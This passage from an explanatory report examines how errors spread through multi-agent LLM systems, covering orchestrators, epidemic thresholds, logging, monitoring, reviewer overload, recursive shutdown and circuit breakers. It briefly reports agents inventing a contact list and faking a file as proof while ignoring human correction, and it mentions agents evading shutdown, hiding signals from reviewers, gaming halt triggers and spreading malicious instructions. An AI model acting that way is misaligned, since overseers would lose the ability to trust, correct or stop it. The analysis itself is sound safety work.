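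Competition can discourage agents from behaving safely, a kind of failure that a common authority could prevent outright. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the only catch of the day. Next time, more captains will be tempted to ignore the warning. If one company owned all the boats, it could order them home. With a hundred owners, restraint costs money, and well-behaved agents may likewise lose business to the rest. Bariach and Law accept that safer agents make a safer environment more likely, but argue that the incentives around the agents need as much attention.

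The boat illustration doesn't show safe agents forming an unsafe group, because ten of the captains were behaving badly from the start. It does suggest that competition between owners can add failures of its own, so the claim that decentralization worsens the problem without creating it is slightly too generous to decentralization. How much competition adds is unknown. In the experiments on credit, letters and guessing games, the researchers controlled every agent and could end the run, so none of these experiments compared the same agents with and without a global arbiter.

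## Whether errors spread further without a coordinator

Suppose the pump maker's stock agent asks for 400 shaft seals in the wrong diameter. In version A, the orchestrator can compare the order with the original request and stop it. In version B, which has no orchestrator, the sourcing agent may find a good price for the wrong seals, the ordering agent may buy them and the payments agent may pay for them. This is the usual reason for expecting errors to spread further without a coordinator. But the orchestrator could also get the diameter wrong, and then every other agent would receive the mistake at once.

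Researchers have tested this by comparing teams with and without an orchestrator, and by planting a mistake and tracking where it goes.

### Teams with and without an orchestrator

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repairs and command-line work. Models worked alone or in teams of three workers, which followed the independent, centralized, decentralized or hybrid design. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same and matched the total computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work.

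| Design | Trace-level error amplification | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |

The decentralized teams had nearly twice the trace-level amplification of the teams with an orchestrator, but a slightly higher success rate. Both can be true because trace-level amplification estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The estimate is based on the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each run's log.

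The paper also reports a task-level ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table imply even lower ratios of about 1.18 for independent agents and 0.98 for peers. By that calculation, the peers failed slightly fewer tasks than one agent working alone.

Amplification also did little to explain which configurations succeeded. In a regression that controlled for the model, the task and other features of coordination, its main effect was not significant (p = 0.658). It seemed to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested. The regression could easily have missed a real effect, though, because each design had one amplification figure for all six benchmarks, which left only five values to analyze.

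Whether peers or an orchestrator did better depended on the task. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator outperformed a single agent by 80.8% and teams of peers by 74.5%. In web research, the gains were 9.2% for peers and 0.2% with an orchestrator. Peers also did better than orchestrated teams on office tasks, but slightly worse on software repairs. Every team did worse than a single agent at Minecraft planning, by 41.5% for peers and 50.3% with an orchestrator. In one example, the orchestrator had one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, when the only necessary step was crafting the item.

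The gap is much larger between teams that check each other's work and teams that don't. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for centralized teams. Peer agents challenge each other during debate, which provides some of the checking an orchestrator would do. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a hub that checks results to reduce error amplification, but its theorem assumes that agents err independently, and language models often don't.

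Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test on three models released after the main study, and neither setup was consistently better. The orchestrator and the peers tied when they ran on GPT-5.2, the peers did better on Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the orchestrator did better on Gemini 3.0 Flash.

The study's main limitation for decentralized systems is that its peers were cooperative and had one owner, which puts them under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance. The results are therefore good evidence about version B of the purchasing department but poor evidence about version C. In version C, a seller's agent that notices the pump maker has ordered too many seals may have no reason to point this out.

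### Planting a faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made one agent in each team unreliable, because it is hard to see how errors spread when they arise on their own. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages on the way to the other agents. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality.

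When one agent was faulty, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. The setup favoured the hierarchies, so these results are weaker support for having a coordinator than they appear. In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker, either a debater or a problem-solver, and never the judge or critic above it, so the experiment didn't test how a hierarchy copes with a faulty coordinator. One of the two flat systems was just a pair of agents in conversation, and the other had a single model play several characters. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

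Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent's access to several answers to the same question, which let it notice when one was wrong. Many orchestrators don't receive duplicate answers. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that agents in a typical hierarchy work on different subtasks, so adding more of them provides no redundancy and every part has to be right. If four workers each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four parts are right only about 81% of the time. An orchestrator that receives one answer per subtask can compare it only with the original request.

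In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what the earlier experiment left out by planting a false claim in either the central agent or a worker in two systems with a star layout. When the claim started in the central agent, every agent adopted it. When it started in a worker, the central agent limited its spread to 15.9% of agents in one system and 9.7% in the other.

The researchers also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent of each of six popular frameworks. Two frameworks used a chain layout, two a star and two a mesh. In the chains the notice spread one agent at a time, and in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three steps. All the agents had adopted it by the end in five of the six frameworks, even in some that had a reviewer agent.

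The later the researchers intervened, the more work had to be undone. At step 2, the agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated work. By step 6 they had produced 3.9 rounds, because they had based later work on the false notice and that work was consistent with it. If the pump maker noticed the wrong diameter only after the ordering agent had chosen a supplier and the freight agent had booked a truck, correcting the number would be easier than undoing those decisions.

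Failures that arise without deliberately injected errors also point to missing checks. Cemri and colleagues developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes from 150 runs that experts annotated by hand. Kim and colleagues describe it as covering poor specification, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports that misalignment and missing verification dominated. Both can occur under an orchestrator, so having one doesn't prove that anyone verifies the result.

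A shared store of information may be riskier than direct links between agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes MedSentry, a study of medical agents in which designs with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralized designs absorbed local errors before they spread. Version B of the purchasing department is decentralized but relies on a shared database, so the pump maker could have the more dangerous arrangement without having considered the database as a separate design choice.

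### Results from 2026 models

Newer experiments suggest that comparing workflows only by whether they have a coordinator is too crude. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents in three workflows, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks. Some messages never arrived, while others arrived late, out of date, incomplete or corrupted. Under these faults, the Flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a workflow under a supervisor.

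Flat is a chain with one extra link, so its advantage is not evidence that peer-to-peer systems do better. A worker sends its evidence to a verifier, as in the ordinary chain, but also sends a copy straight to the agent that makes the final decision. The faults affected the first route and left the copy intact. Nearly all of Flat's advantage came from faults at the point where the worker handed over its evidence. With faults at earlier stages, the three workflows differed by less than one percentage point. The scoring also favored Flat, because on some tasks a right answer counted as a success only if the expected evidence arrived too. The experiment supports having a second route for important information, which a company can provide with or without an orchestrator.

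Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. When a message lost some of its contents but remained readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. A lost message usually stops the work, but an order confirmation missing its delivery date can pass through several agents before anyone notices.

Where an error starts can matter more than the path it takes between agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into six kinds of workflow, including a mesh. The workflows ran on three Qwen models and answered questions that required facts from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. With one model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

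In version C, a wrong specification in the public registry would be a shared error of this kind. Removing links between agents wouldn't help, because each agent could still read the wrong entry. An orchestrator's instructions are also a shared input, which helps explain why Xie and colleagues found mistakes at the centre of a star to be so harmful.

Stronger models don't reliably stop errors from spreading. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every workflow, but its multi-agent accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points after a shared error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Jia and colleagues planted faults in three architectures. Stronger models weren't always more robust, though architectures with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. None of these studies used the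 strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may correct each other more often.

### When an error dies out

Epidemiologists use mathematical models to explain why some infections fade and others take off, and these models apply fairly easily to errors among agents. An error spreads if agents pass it on faster than they drop it. How fast they pass it on depends on both the agents and how they are linked.

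Xie and colleagues write s_i(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted an error at step t. Let β be the probability that an agent with the error passes it over one link in one step, and δ the probability that an agent with the error drops it in one step. Let a_ij be 1 if agent j sends messages to agent i, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t))]

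The first term covers an agent that already has the error and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't have it and picks it up from at least one neighbour. At the start, hardly any agents have the error, so 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, and the chance of catching it from at least one neighbour is close to the sum of the separate chances. For all agents together, this gives

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

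where A is the grid of all the a_ij values and I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged.

The growth of the error now depends on the largest eigenvalue of A, written λ₁. To find an eigenvalue, give every agent a number and add up the numbers of each agent's neighbours. If every total is the same multiple of the agent's own number, that multiple is an eigenvalue. In the pattern that belongs to λ₁, the error grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ₁ at each step. It shrinks if this factor is below 1, which means

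β/δ < 1/λ₁

For an outbreak to die out, the ratio of transmission to recovery must therefore be below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), covering any network of two-way links and a wide range of virus-spread models. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) states that an outbreak below the threshold dies out exponentially.

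The eigenvalue is easy to find for simple networks. If each agent in a ring of 100 has the number 1, its two neighbours' numbers add up to 2, so the eigenvalue is 2. If all 100 agents are linked to each other, each has 99 neighbours and the eigenvalue is 99. In a star with one hub and 99 workers, let each worker have the number 1 and the hub √99. The workers' numbers add up to 99, which is √99 times the hub's number. Each worker's only neighbour is the hub, whose number is √99 times the worker's. The eigenvalue is therefore √99, or about 9.95.

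Suppose an error has a 4% chance of crossing a link at each step and a 20% chance of being dropped, a ratio of 0.2:

| Network of 100 agents | Links | Largest eigenvalue | Threshold for β/δ | Growth per step when β/δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 2 | 0.50 | × 0.88 |
| Star | 99 | 9.95 | 0.10 | × 1.20 |
| All linked | 4,950 | 99 | 0.01 | × 4.76 |

The same error dies out in the ring, grows slowly in the star and grows rapidly when every agent is linked to every other. The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, so the difference between them comes from how concentrated those links are. If every agent in a mesh of 100 is linked to nine others, the eigenvalue is 9 and the mesh is slightly safer than the star on this measure. The mesh is slightly less safe than the star with ten links per agent, and far less safe when it is densely linked.

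The threshold is more reliable for identifying safe networks than dangerous ones. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that if agents can't catch an error twice, an outbreak on a ring can stay small even above the threshold. The error can only spread in two directions around the ring, and it stops in each direction when it reaches an agent that doesn't pass it on.

The threshold can also be misleading for a one-way chain of agents. No message returns to an earlier agent, so the chain's largest eigenvalue is zero and an error can't circulate indefinitely. But the error can still travel from the first agent to the last and spoil the final result, such as an order for seals.

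### Whether agents behave like the model

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested whether extra links spread errors further among six copies of grok-4.3. One copy started with a false claim, and the researchers counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.67 in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours and 1.67 when all six were linked. A third of the neighbours who received the claim adopted it in every network, so the error spread further in denser networks only because more agents received it.

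On the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, 20% of the other agents in the ring adopted the error, compared with 33% in each of the two denser networks. These figures suggest that errors spread further in denser networks, but they don't show what would happen in a large market, because an error can't spread far among only six agents.

Adding links increases the risk only if agents send as much over each link as they did before. Niu and colleagues prove that if equally susceptible agents each divide a fixed budget of messages among their contacts, the threshold no longer depends on density. In a simulation of 32 agents under this rule, the chance that an error would reach at least seven of them still varied somewhat with the number of links. Software agents have no natural message limit, since one that asks three suppliers for quotes can easily ask thirty. But an owner can limit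 how many messages its own agent sends, and a registry could set a limit for its members.

Agents also use links to check each other, so removing links can make them less accurate. Niu and colleagues work through a case with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, each agent needs opinions from 16 neighbours. When agents were moderately credulous, a network with 16 neighbours each stayed below the threshold, and serious outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of simulations. With 30 neighbours each, they occurred in 19.6%. When agents adopted claims twice as readily, no network was both accurate enough and below the threshold. The calculation assumes independent opinions, and correlated errors would make the accuracy target harder or impossible to reach.

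The most worrying evidence is how slowly agents recover from errors. Xie and colleagues fitted the spreading equation to their experiments and obtained a transmission rate of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025 for the mesh. The ratio is about 15, while the threshold above which errors persist is only 0.5 even for the ring. For the star, the fitted recovery rate was zero. At rates like these, topology affects how quickly an error spreads, and from where, but it won't make the error die out. Bajaj and colleagues also found a lack of correction in their lending experiments, although smaller models stayed more independent than larger ones.

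In the spreading experiments, the error was a plausible planted claim that the agents may have had no easy way to disprove. Agents that can check a claim, for example by looking up a seal's diameter in a catalogue, should recover more often. Assessors should still measure recovery before anyone relies on a sparse network for safety. A simple test is to give an agent a false claim, let it continue working, and see how often it drops the claim without help.

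### Instructions that spread

A malicious instruction can spread like an error if an agent that reads it may pass it on. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work, *Agent Smith*, in which harmful behaviour spread among randomly paired agents. They caution that such cases differ from ordinary factual mistakes, mostly in ways that make the threshold less reassuring.

Unlike a mistake, an attack is worded deliberately, and the attacker will probably choose wording that agents tend to accept and repeat. The attacker may also be able to choose where the message starts, and the centre of a star network is an obvious choice. If one attempt dies out, the attacker can try another. A network therefore has to be below the threshold for the most contagious message an attacker can devise, whereas for mistakes it may be enough to be below the threshold for typical ones.

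Recovering from an unauthorised instruction also differs from recovering from a false fact. An agent might drop a false diameter because a catalogue contradicts it. An instruction isn't true or false, so checking facts won't necessarily expose the problem. The agent has to recognise that the sender had no authority to give it, which is harder when the message has passed through several agents and the original sender is no longer obvious.

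Filters can reduce the spread of errors without changing which agents communicate with each other. Xie and colleagues built one that sits between the agents and splits each message into claims. It compares each claim with a record of those it has confirmed, blocks claims that contradict the record, and either sends uncertain claims for further checking or labels them unverified. The filter prevented false claims from taking hold in at least 89% of runs, including runs with deliberate attacks.

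The pump maker could install such a filter in version A or B, because it controls the route every message takes. In version C, it could filter what its own four agents receive, but not what a supplier's agent receives from a subcontractor. Nobody could keep the complete record of claims that the filter uses. The pump maker could still protect itself fairly well, but the instruction might keep spreading among everyone else's agents and come back in a different form.

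### The orchestrator as checkpoint and as weak point

Whether an orchestrator helps depends on how often it catches other agents' errors and how often it makes its own. Suppose ten workers each make an error in 5% of jobs, and their errors don't spread. Each job then has an average of 0.5 wrong outputs. An orchestrator that catches 80% of these errors reduces the average to 0.1. But if the orchestrator also issues a bad instruction in 2% of jobs, spoiling all ten workers' output, the average rises to about 0.3. That is still better than having no orchestrator, although the orchestrator now causes two-thirds of the remaining wrong outputs. If it issued bad instructions in more than about 4% of jobs, the system would produce fewer wrong outputs without it.

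These averages don't show that the orchestrator also changes the kind of failure. The company gets frequent small mistakes without the orchestrator. Adding it makes those less common, but occasionally everything in a job is wrong. A business that can return the wrong seals may be happy to accept that. A hospital or a bank may care more about the worst case, and would want an independent check on the orchestrator's instructions before the workers act on them.

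Some evidence suggests that an orchestrator doesn't have to be especially capable. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. The margins were small, and the experiment tested ability, not what happens when the orchestrator starts from a false premise. Still, the result suggests that a company worried about errors shouldn't spend its whole budget on the orchestrator.

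Huang and colleagues told each agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these measures helped most in a linear system and a flat one, and recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent. Neither measure requires an agent that assigns work, so a company that removes its orchestrator can keep much of the protection if it replaces the orchestrator's checks with ones like these.

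The pump maker can also predict how errors will spread if it has access to every agent. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent in a workflow altered the errors it received, then combined the measurements according to which agents passed work to which. Their predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The pump maker could do this for version B, but not for version C, where it can test only its own agents.

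Present evidence gives more reason to worry about lost checks and dense links between agents than about the loss of an orchestrator. In the study by Kim and colleagues, peer agents did about as well as centralized teams because they debated, and the worst design was the one in which agents did not compare results. The second assumption of an ordinary assessment, that some person or check catches an error before it spreads, is therefore unsafe in all three versions of the purchasing department. In versions A and B, the company can fix this. In version C, it can add checks at its own boundary but has to hope that the others do the same.

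An open system may also develop unplanned hubs. If 99 companies' agents all book trucks through one freight firm's agent and rarely deal with each other, they form the same star as a team with an orchestrator. Prakash and colleagues note that in networks where a few members have a very large share of the links, the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows. The freight agent could pass a wrong delivery date to all 99 companies, but it would have no duty to check their orders and couldn't see their original requests. An assessor who found no orchestrator in version C would still need to identify the agents everyone else depends on.

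## Seeing the whole system and stopping it

The freight agent that 99 companies depend on is easy to overlook, because each company can see only its own bookings. An ordinary risk assessment assumes that someone can see the whole system and stop it. That person needs a view of what the agents do, records a human can read, enough time to act, and the power to halt the agents.

The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. They can't do that if it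 acts faster than they can follow, although the article doesn't list time as a separate requirement. One of the Act's recitals, or explanatory passages, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers need competence, training and authority. The pump maker's purchasing agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as hiring and policing, but Article 14 still describes clearly what oversight involves.

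Microsoft takes a similar position. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released a 37-page draft code in September 2026, meant to keep people in meaningful control of its future models. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes more specific proposals that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a month later. He called for an "emergency brake" that would let someone with the right authority halt a model partway through its work. He also wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and wants the controls on a model to sit outside the model.

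Both are written for organisations that supply or run the system. Article 14 divides the work between a provider, which builds the system, and a deployer, which uses it. Version C of the purchasing department has many providers and many deployers, but none of them is responsible for the whole system.

### How much a partial log shows

Suppose an investigator can get logs from a random 60% of the agents in a large open market. The investigator can read both ends of about 36% of the links between agents (0.6 × 0.6). If an order passes through six agents, the investigator can follow it from start to finish only about 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶).

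| Agents with logs | Links visible at both ends | Chains of six fully visible |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 64% | 26% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% |

Coverage has to be nearly complete before the investigator can follow most long chains. At 90% coverage, which most companies would consider good record-keeping, almost half of long chains still have a gap.

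The odds are better if the investigator needs only a partial record of what happened. A log from one end of a link shows what that agent sent or received, and at 60% coverage at least one end has a log 84% of the time. About 99.6% of six-agent chains include at least one agent with a log. An investigator would therefore usually find some sign of a problem but be unable to follow it through the whole chain.

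Real logs aren't scattered at random either. A company tends to log most of its agents or hardly any, so a chain that stays inside one company is easier to follow than the table suggests. A chain through six unrelated companies is closer to the calculation, but it could be even harder to follow, because an owner with something to hide is the least likely to hand over a log. A missing log also matters far more for some agents than for others. If the freight agent has no log, every chain that passes through it has a gap there.

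Even complete message logs can miss coordination that involves no messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit communication channel. An investigator who read one station's log would have found only a series of price changes, and would have had to compare the prices of all the stations in a market to see the pattern.

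### Watching the pattern of links

Interaction-graph monitoring is meant to find such patterns automatically. The software represents each agent as a point and each message or payment as a line between two points, and updates this graph as the agents work. It can flag a sudden jump in traffic, an agent that is gaining an unusual share of the links, or a group of agents that deal mostly with each other.

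*SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind that plugs into an existing multi-agent system and runs independently of the working agents. A language model compares the behaviour in the graph with the owner's security policies and raises an alert when something breaks them. People review the alerts to reduce false alarms. The pump maker could use a tool like this in version A or B, because in both versions every message between its agents passes through software the company owns.

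When several companies are involved, someone has to be able to see all the messages. An online marketplace can, because every offer and acceptance goes through its servers, and it can look for sellers whose agents raise prices together. Reid and colleagues suggest that the members of a federated system could also agree to share their monitoring data with whoever runs the common infrastructure.

The ten manufacturers whose agents built a shared freight calendar had no such operator. If each company had graphed its own agent's dealings, it would have seen one line, from its purchasing agent to the freight firm. Only the combined graph would have shown ten companies adjusting their delivery dates to match each other. The freight firm could have drawn that graph from its own bookings, but it was earning money from the arrangement and had no reason to warn anyone.

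Tomašev and colleagues want to use interaction graphs to spot groups of agents whose joint abilities are growing quickly. They point out that methods designed for human social networks may not transfer easily. An owner can delete and restart an agent, or copy it, and an agent can create proxies, so one participant may appear in the graph as several. Their proposal avoids much of this difficulty by assuming a managed market with a central directory in which every agent must register.

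An open environment has no such market. Reid and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't transfer there, because no platform sits between the participants. As a result, nobody can see the whole system, and nobody is responsible for maintaining the monitor. Volunteers could pool their data, or statisticians could estimate the whole from a part, but the report describes these methods as early-stage. In the 60% example, if the sample were truly random, an analyst could estimate the total number of links by dividing the number seen by 0.36. But no such correction would reveal which agents the missing links had joined, which an investigator would need to know to find a hidden hub.

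### More decisions than people can review

Complete records are useful only if people can understand them. In a multi-agent system, the reasoning behind one decision may be spread over several agents' contexts, so a reviewer could read every log and still not know why the pump maker bought from a particular supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short readable summary to each handoff, stating the objective, sender, receiver and task. They also suggest giving reviewers completed jobs and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct what happened. Agents may also communicate in shorthand or hidden signals that people can't interpret, and then even a complete log won't help much.

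Time is even scarcer, and centralized systems have this problem too. If the pump maker's four agents each propose 50 actions an hour and one employee has to approve them all, the employee has 18 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on each would take about seven employees, which might cost more than having people do the purchasing.

Reid and colleagues describe how that employee's reviewing tends to get worse. People who review automated work start to trust it too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests wear down their attention until approving becomes a reflex. Over time they may lose the skills they'd need to notice a mistake. All this can be under way long before a serious error gets through. The report gives no measured rates for agent systems, so an assessor can't look up how many errors a tired reviewer will miss. But Anthropic found that experienced users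 of Claude Code approve everything automatically more often than new users do, which is at least consistent with the mechanisms the report describes.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the company test its own reviewers by planting known errors among the approval requests and comparing how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. They also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds staff. Low-risk actions that the company can undo may not need human approval.

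Automated monitors could take over some of the oversight from humans. Tomašev and colleagues expect interactions between agents to outpace human overseers, and suggest that some automated systems may need permission to stop agents on their own. They also suggest that weaker AI systems might be used to oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research.

In version C, the pump maker can slow only its own side. If it makes its ordering agent wait an hour for a person's approval, the supplier's agent may sell the seals to a faster buyer. A delay that applies to everybody avoids this disadvantage, which is why Reid and colleagues assign mandatory transaction delays to the operator of shared infrastructure, but an open market has no such operator.

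### Stopping an agent and everything it started

People can also fail to correct a problem that they see, understand and have plenty of time to fix. In the AI Village research project, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. According to Reid and colleagues, another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

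Telling an agent that it is wrong is no substitute for being able to stop it. Stopping one agent may not be enough either, because it may have started others.

Suppose the pump maker's sourcing agent starts 12 sub-agents to collect quotes, and each can place sample orders of up to $200. The staff notice that the agent is using the wrong diameter and shut it down. Unless the shutdown instruction is passed on to the 12 sub-agents, they keep ordering samples with no supervisor. Engineers call these orphaned agents, and the staff may not know they exist.

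The first defence is recursive shutdown. Each agent's software keeps a record of the sub-agents it has started, and when somebody stops the agent, the software sends them a stop signal. Their software does the same for any agents they have started, and so on down every branch. This works as long as the records are complete and the top agent doesn't crash before sending the signal.

Time limits cover that case. If every sub-agent shuts itself down after an hour, an orphan can last no longer than that, even if no one knows it exists. But the limit has to apply to the whole branch, because otherwise a sub-agent could start a replacement with a fresh hour just before its own time ran out, and the work might never end.

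An hour is still long enough to do damage. If each of the 12 orphans placed a $200 order every ten minutes, they would spend $14,400 in that hour. A resource cap limits this. With a joint spending cap of $2,000, the payment software would refuse every order after the tenth. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping how many sub-agents can run at once and how often they can call outside services. These caps work even if nobody notices a fault, so they are especially valuable where reviewers are overloaded.

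Caps may also be the main defence against a more extreme failure, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues consider this barely within what a company deploying agents can address. The company can also reduce the likelihood by using a model that isn't capable enough to do it, but setting that threshold is more a job for AI laboratories and safety researchers.

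Tomašev and colleagues add two requirements for groups of agents. The system must track work that one agent delegates to another, so that an overseer can interrupt the whole job, and it must be able to resume safely after a false alarm. They assume a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose operator can follow a delegated task wherever it goes. In version C, the pump maker can follow a task only on its own servers. Its software can send a stop signal to a supplier's agent, but that agent's owner decides whether the signal has any effect.

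### When one company stops and the others carry on

Suppose the pump maker discovers that it has ordered 400 seals in the wrong diameter, and it halts all four of its agents. By then the supplier's agent has accepted the order, a subcontractor's agent has bought the rubber, and a freight firm's agent has booked a truck. These agents all have what appears to be a valid order, so they continue. The halt prevents the pump maker's agents from making more mistakes, but it doesn't cancel the order they already placed.

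It may even cause new problems. The supplier's agent might ask whether a later delivery date is acceptable and get no answer. An invoice for an earlier, correct order might go unpaid because the payments agent is off as well. The designer of a single machine can usually define a safe state. A robot arm, for example, can stop moving. But whether a half-finished purchase among four companies is in a safe state depends on what the other companies do with the open order, and they would need to have agreed on that beforehand.

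How much halting an agent helps everyone else depends on the agent's position in the network. The network's largest eigenvalue determines the threshold for spreading, and halting one agent in a fully linked mesh of 100 lowers it only from 99 to 98. Halting the hub of a star network cuts every link, but the company that first notices a problem is unlikely to own the hub.

Undoing completed actions is harder still. A company can't take back a commitment to another company by itself, which Reid and colleagues call "cross-boundary irreversibility." In version A, the pump maker could cancel an internal request by editing its own database. Once a supplier has shipped goods or hired a subcontractor to fill an order, the pump maker has to ask for the supplier's cooperation, use any dispute process in the contract, or go to court. Agents can make such commitments in seconds, but these remedies take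 days or months. Sharing confidential data is even harder to reverse than a payment, because a supplier can't reliably unlearn a design it has seen.

In the report's example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The negotiation lasts several days, and partway through the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The company intervened in time, but the change never reached the running agent. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

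A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and the company could have added one on its own. Other remedies need both companies to agree. The agents could each restate the terms before committing, which would expose many misunderstandings. A cooling-off period, during which either company could cancel, would give people time to intervene after the agents had finished. Two companies can write such a period into a contract, but the pump maker's agent in version C may be dealing with a supplier it found a minute earlier, with no such contract in place.

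### Trading halts as a working model

Stock markets also have many owners and automated participants that act faster than people can follow, yet trading can be stopped. On March 9, 2020, as fears about the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 7% shortly after the market opened. Every US stock exchange halted trading for 15 minutes under a rule agreed in advance, known as a circuit breaker. The same rule halted the market again on March 12, 16 and 18. A fall of 13% would have brought a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% would have closed the market for the day.

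The trading halts gave people time to think but didn't prevent losses. On March 16, the index finished down about 12% despite the halt.

The case for stopping everywhere at once comes from the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues note that automated trading contributed to the crash, which temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion in share value. During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. But many individual shares, which trade on other exchanges, kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. To undo the damage, the exchanges later had to agree, under rules they already had, to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

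Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for a managed market of agents. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group taking an abnormal share of resources. The software would respond in stages. It might first raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume after somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

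They also want to hide the exact triggers for a halt, because capable agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish theirs. Secrecy makes a halt harder to prepare for, and agents stopped without warning are more likely to leave transactions half finished. One compromise would be to publish what happens during a halt and keep only the thresholds secret.

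Nobody has built an equivalent across agent platforms. Reid and colleagues list what is missing:

- A halt would have to work on many platforms at once.
- Undoing the damage would require coordination between registries that have different operators.
- The operators have no forum in which to plan a joint response.
- It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

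Stock markets are also easier to monitor and pause than agent systems. Exchanges can track a price index, whereas nobody has agreed on a measure of trouble among agents that book trucks, answer patients and write software. Exchanges also know that a 15-minute pause in share trading is tolerable. A general pause for agents would need a list of essential activities to exempt, and someone would have to decide whether to include a hospital's purchasing agent.

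A partial version might be easier. Card issuers can already refuse payments, so a coordinated slowdown in agents' payments would restrain much of version C. It wouldn't affect agents that pass on a false claim or leak data, because those actions require no payment.

### What each owner's own switch is worth

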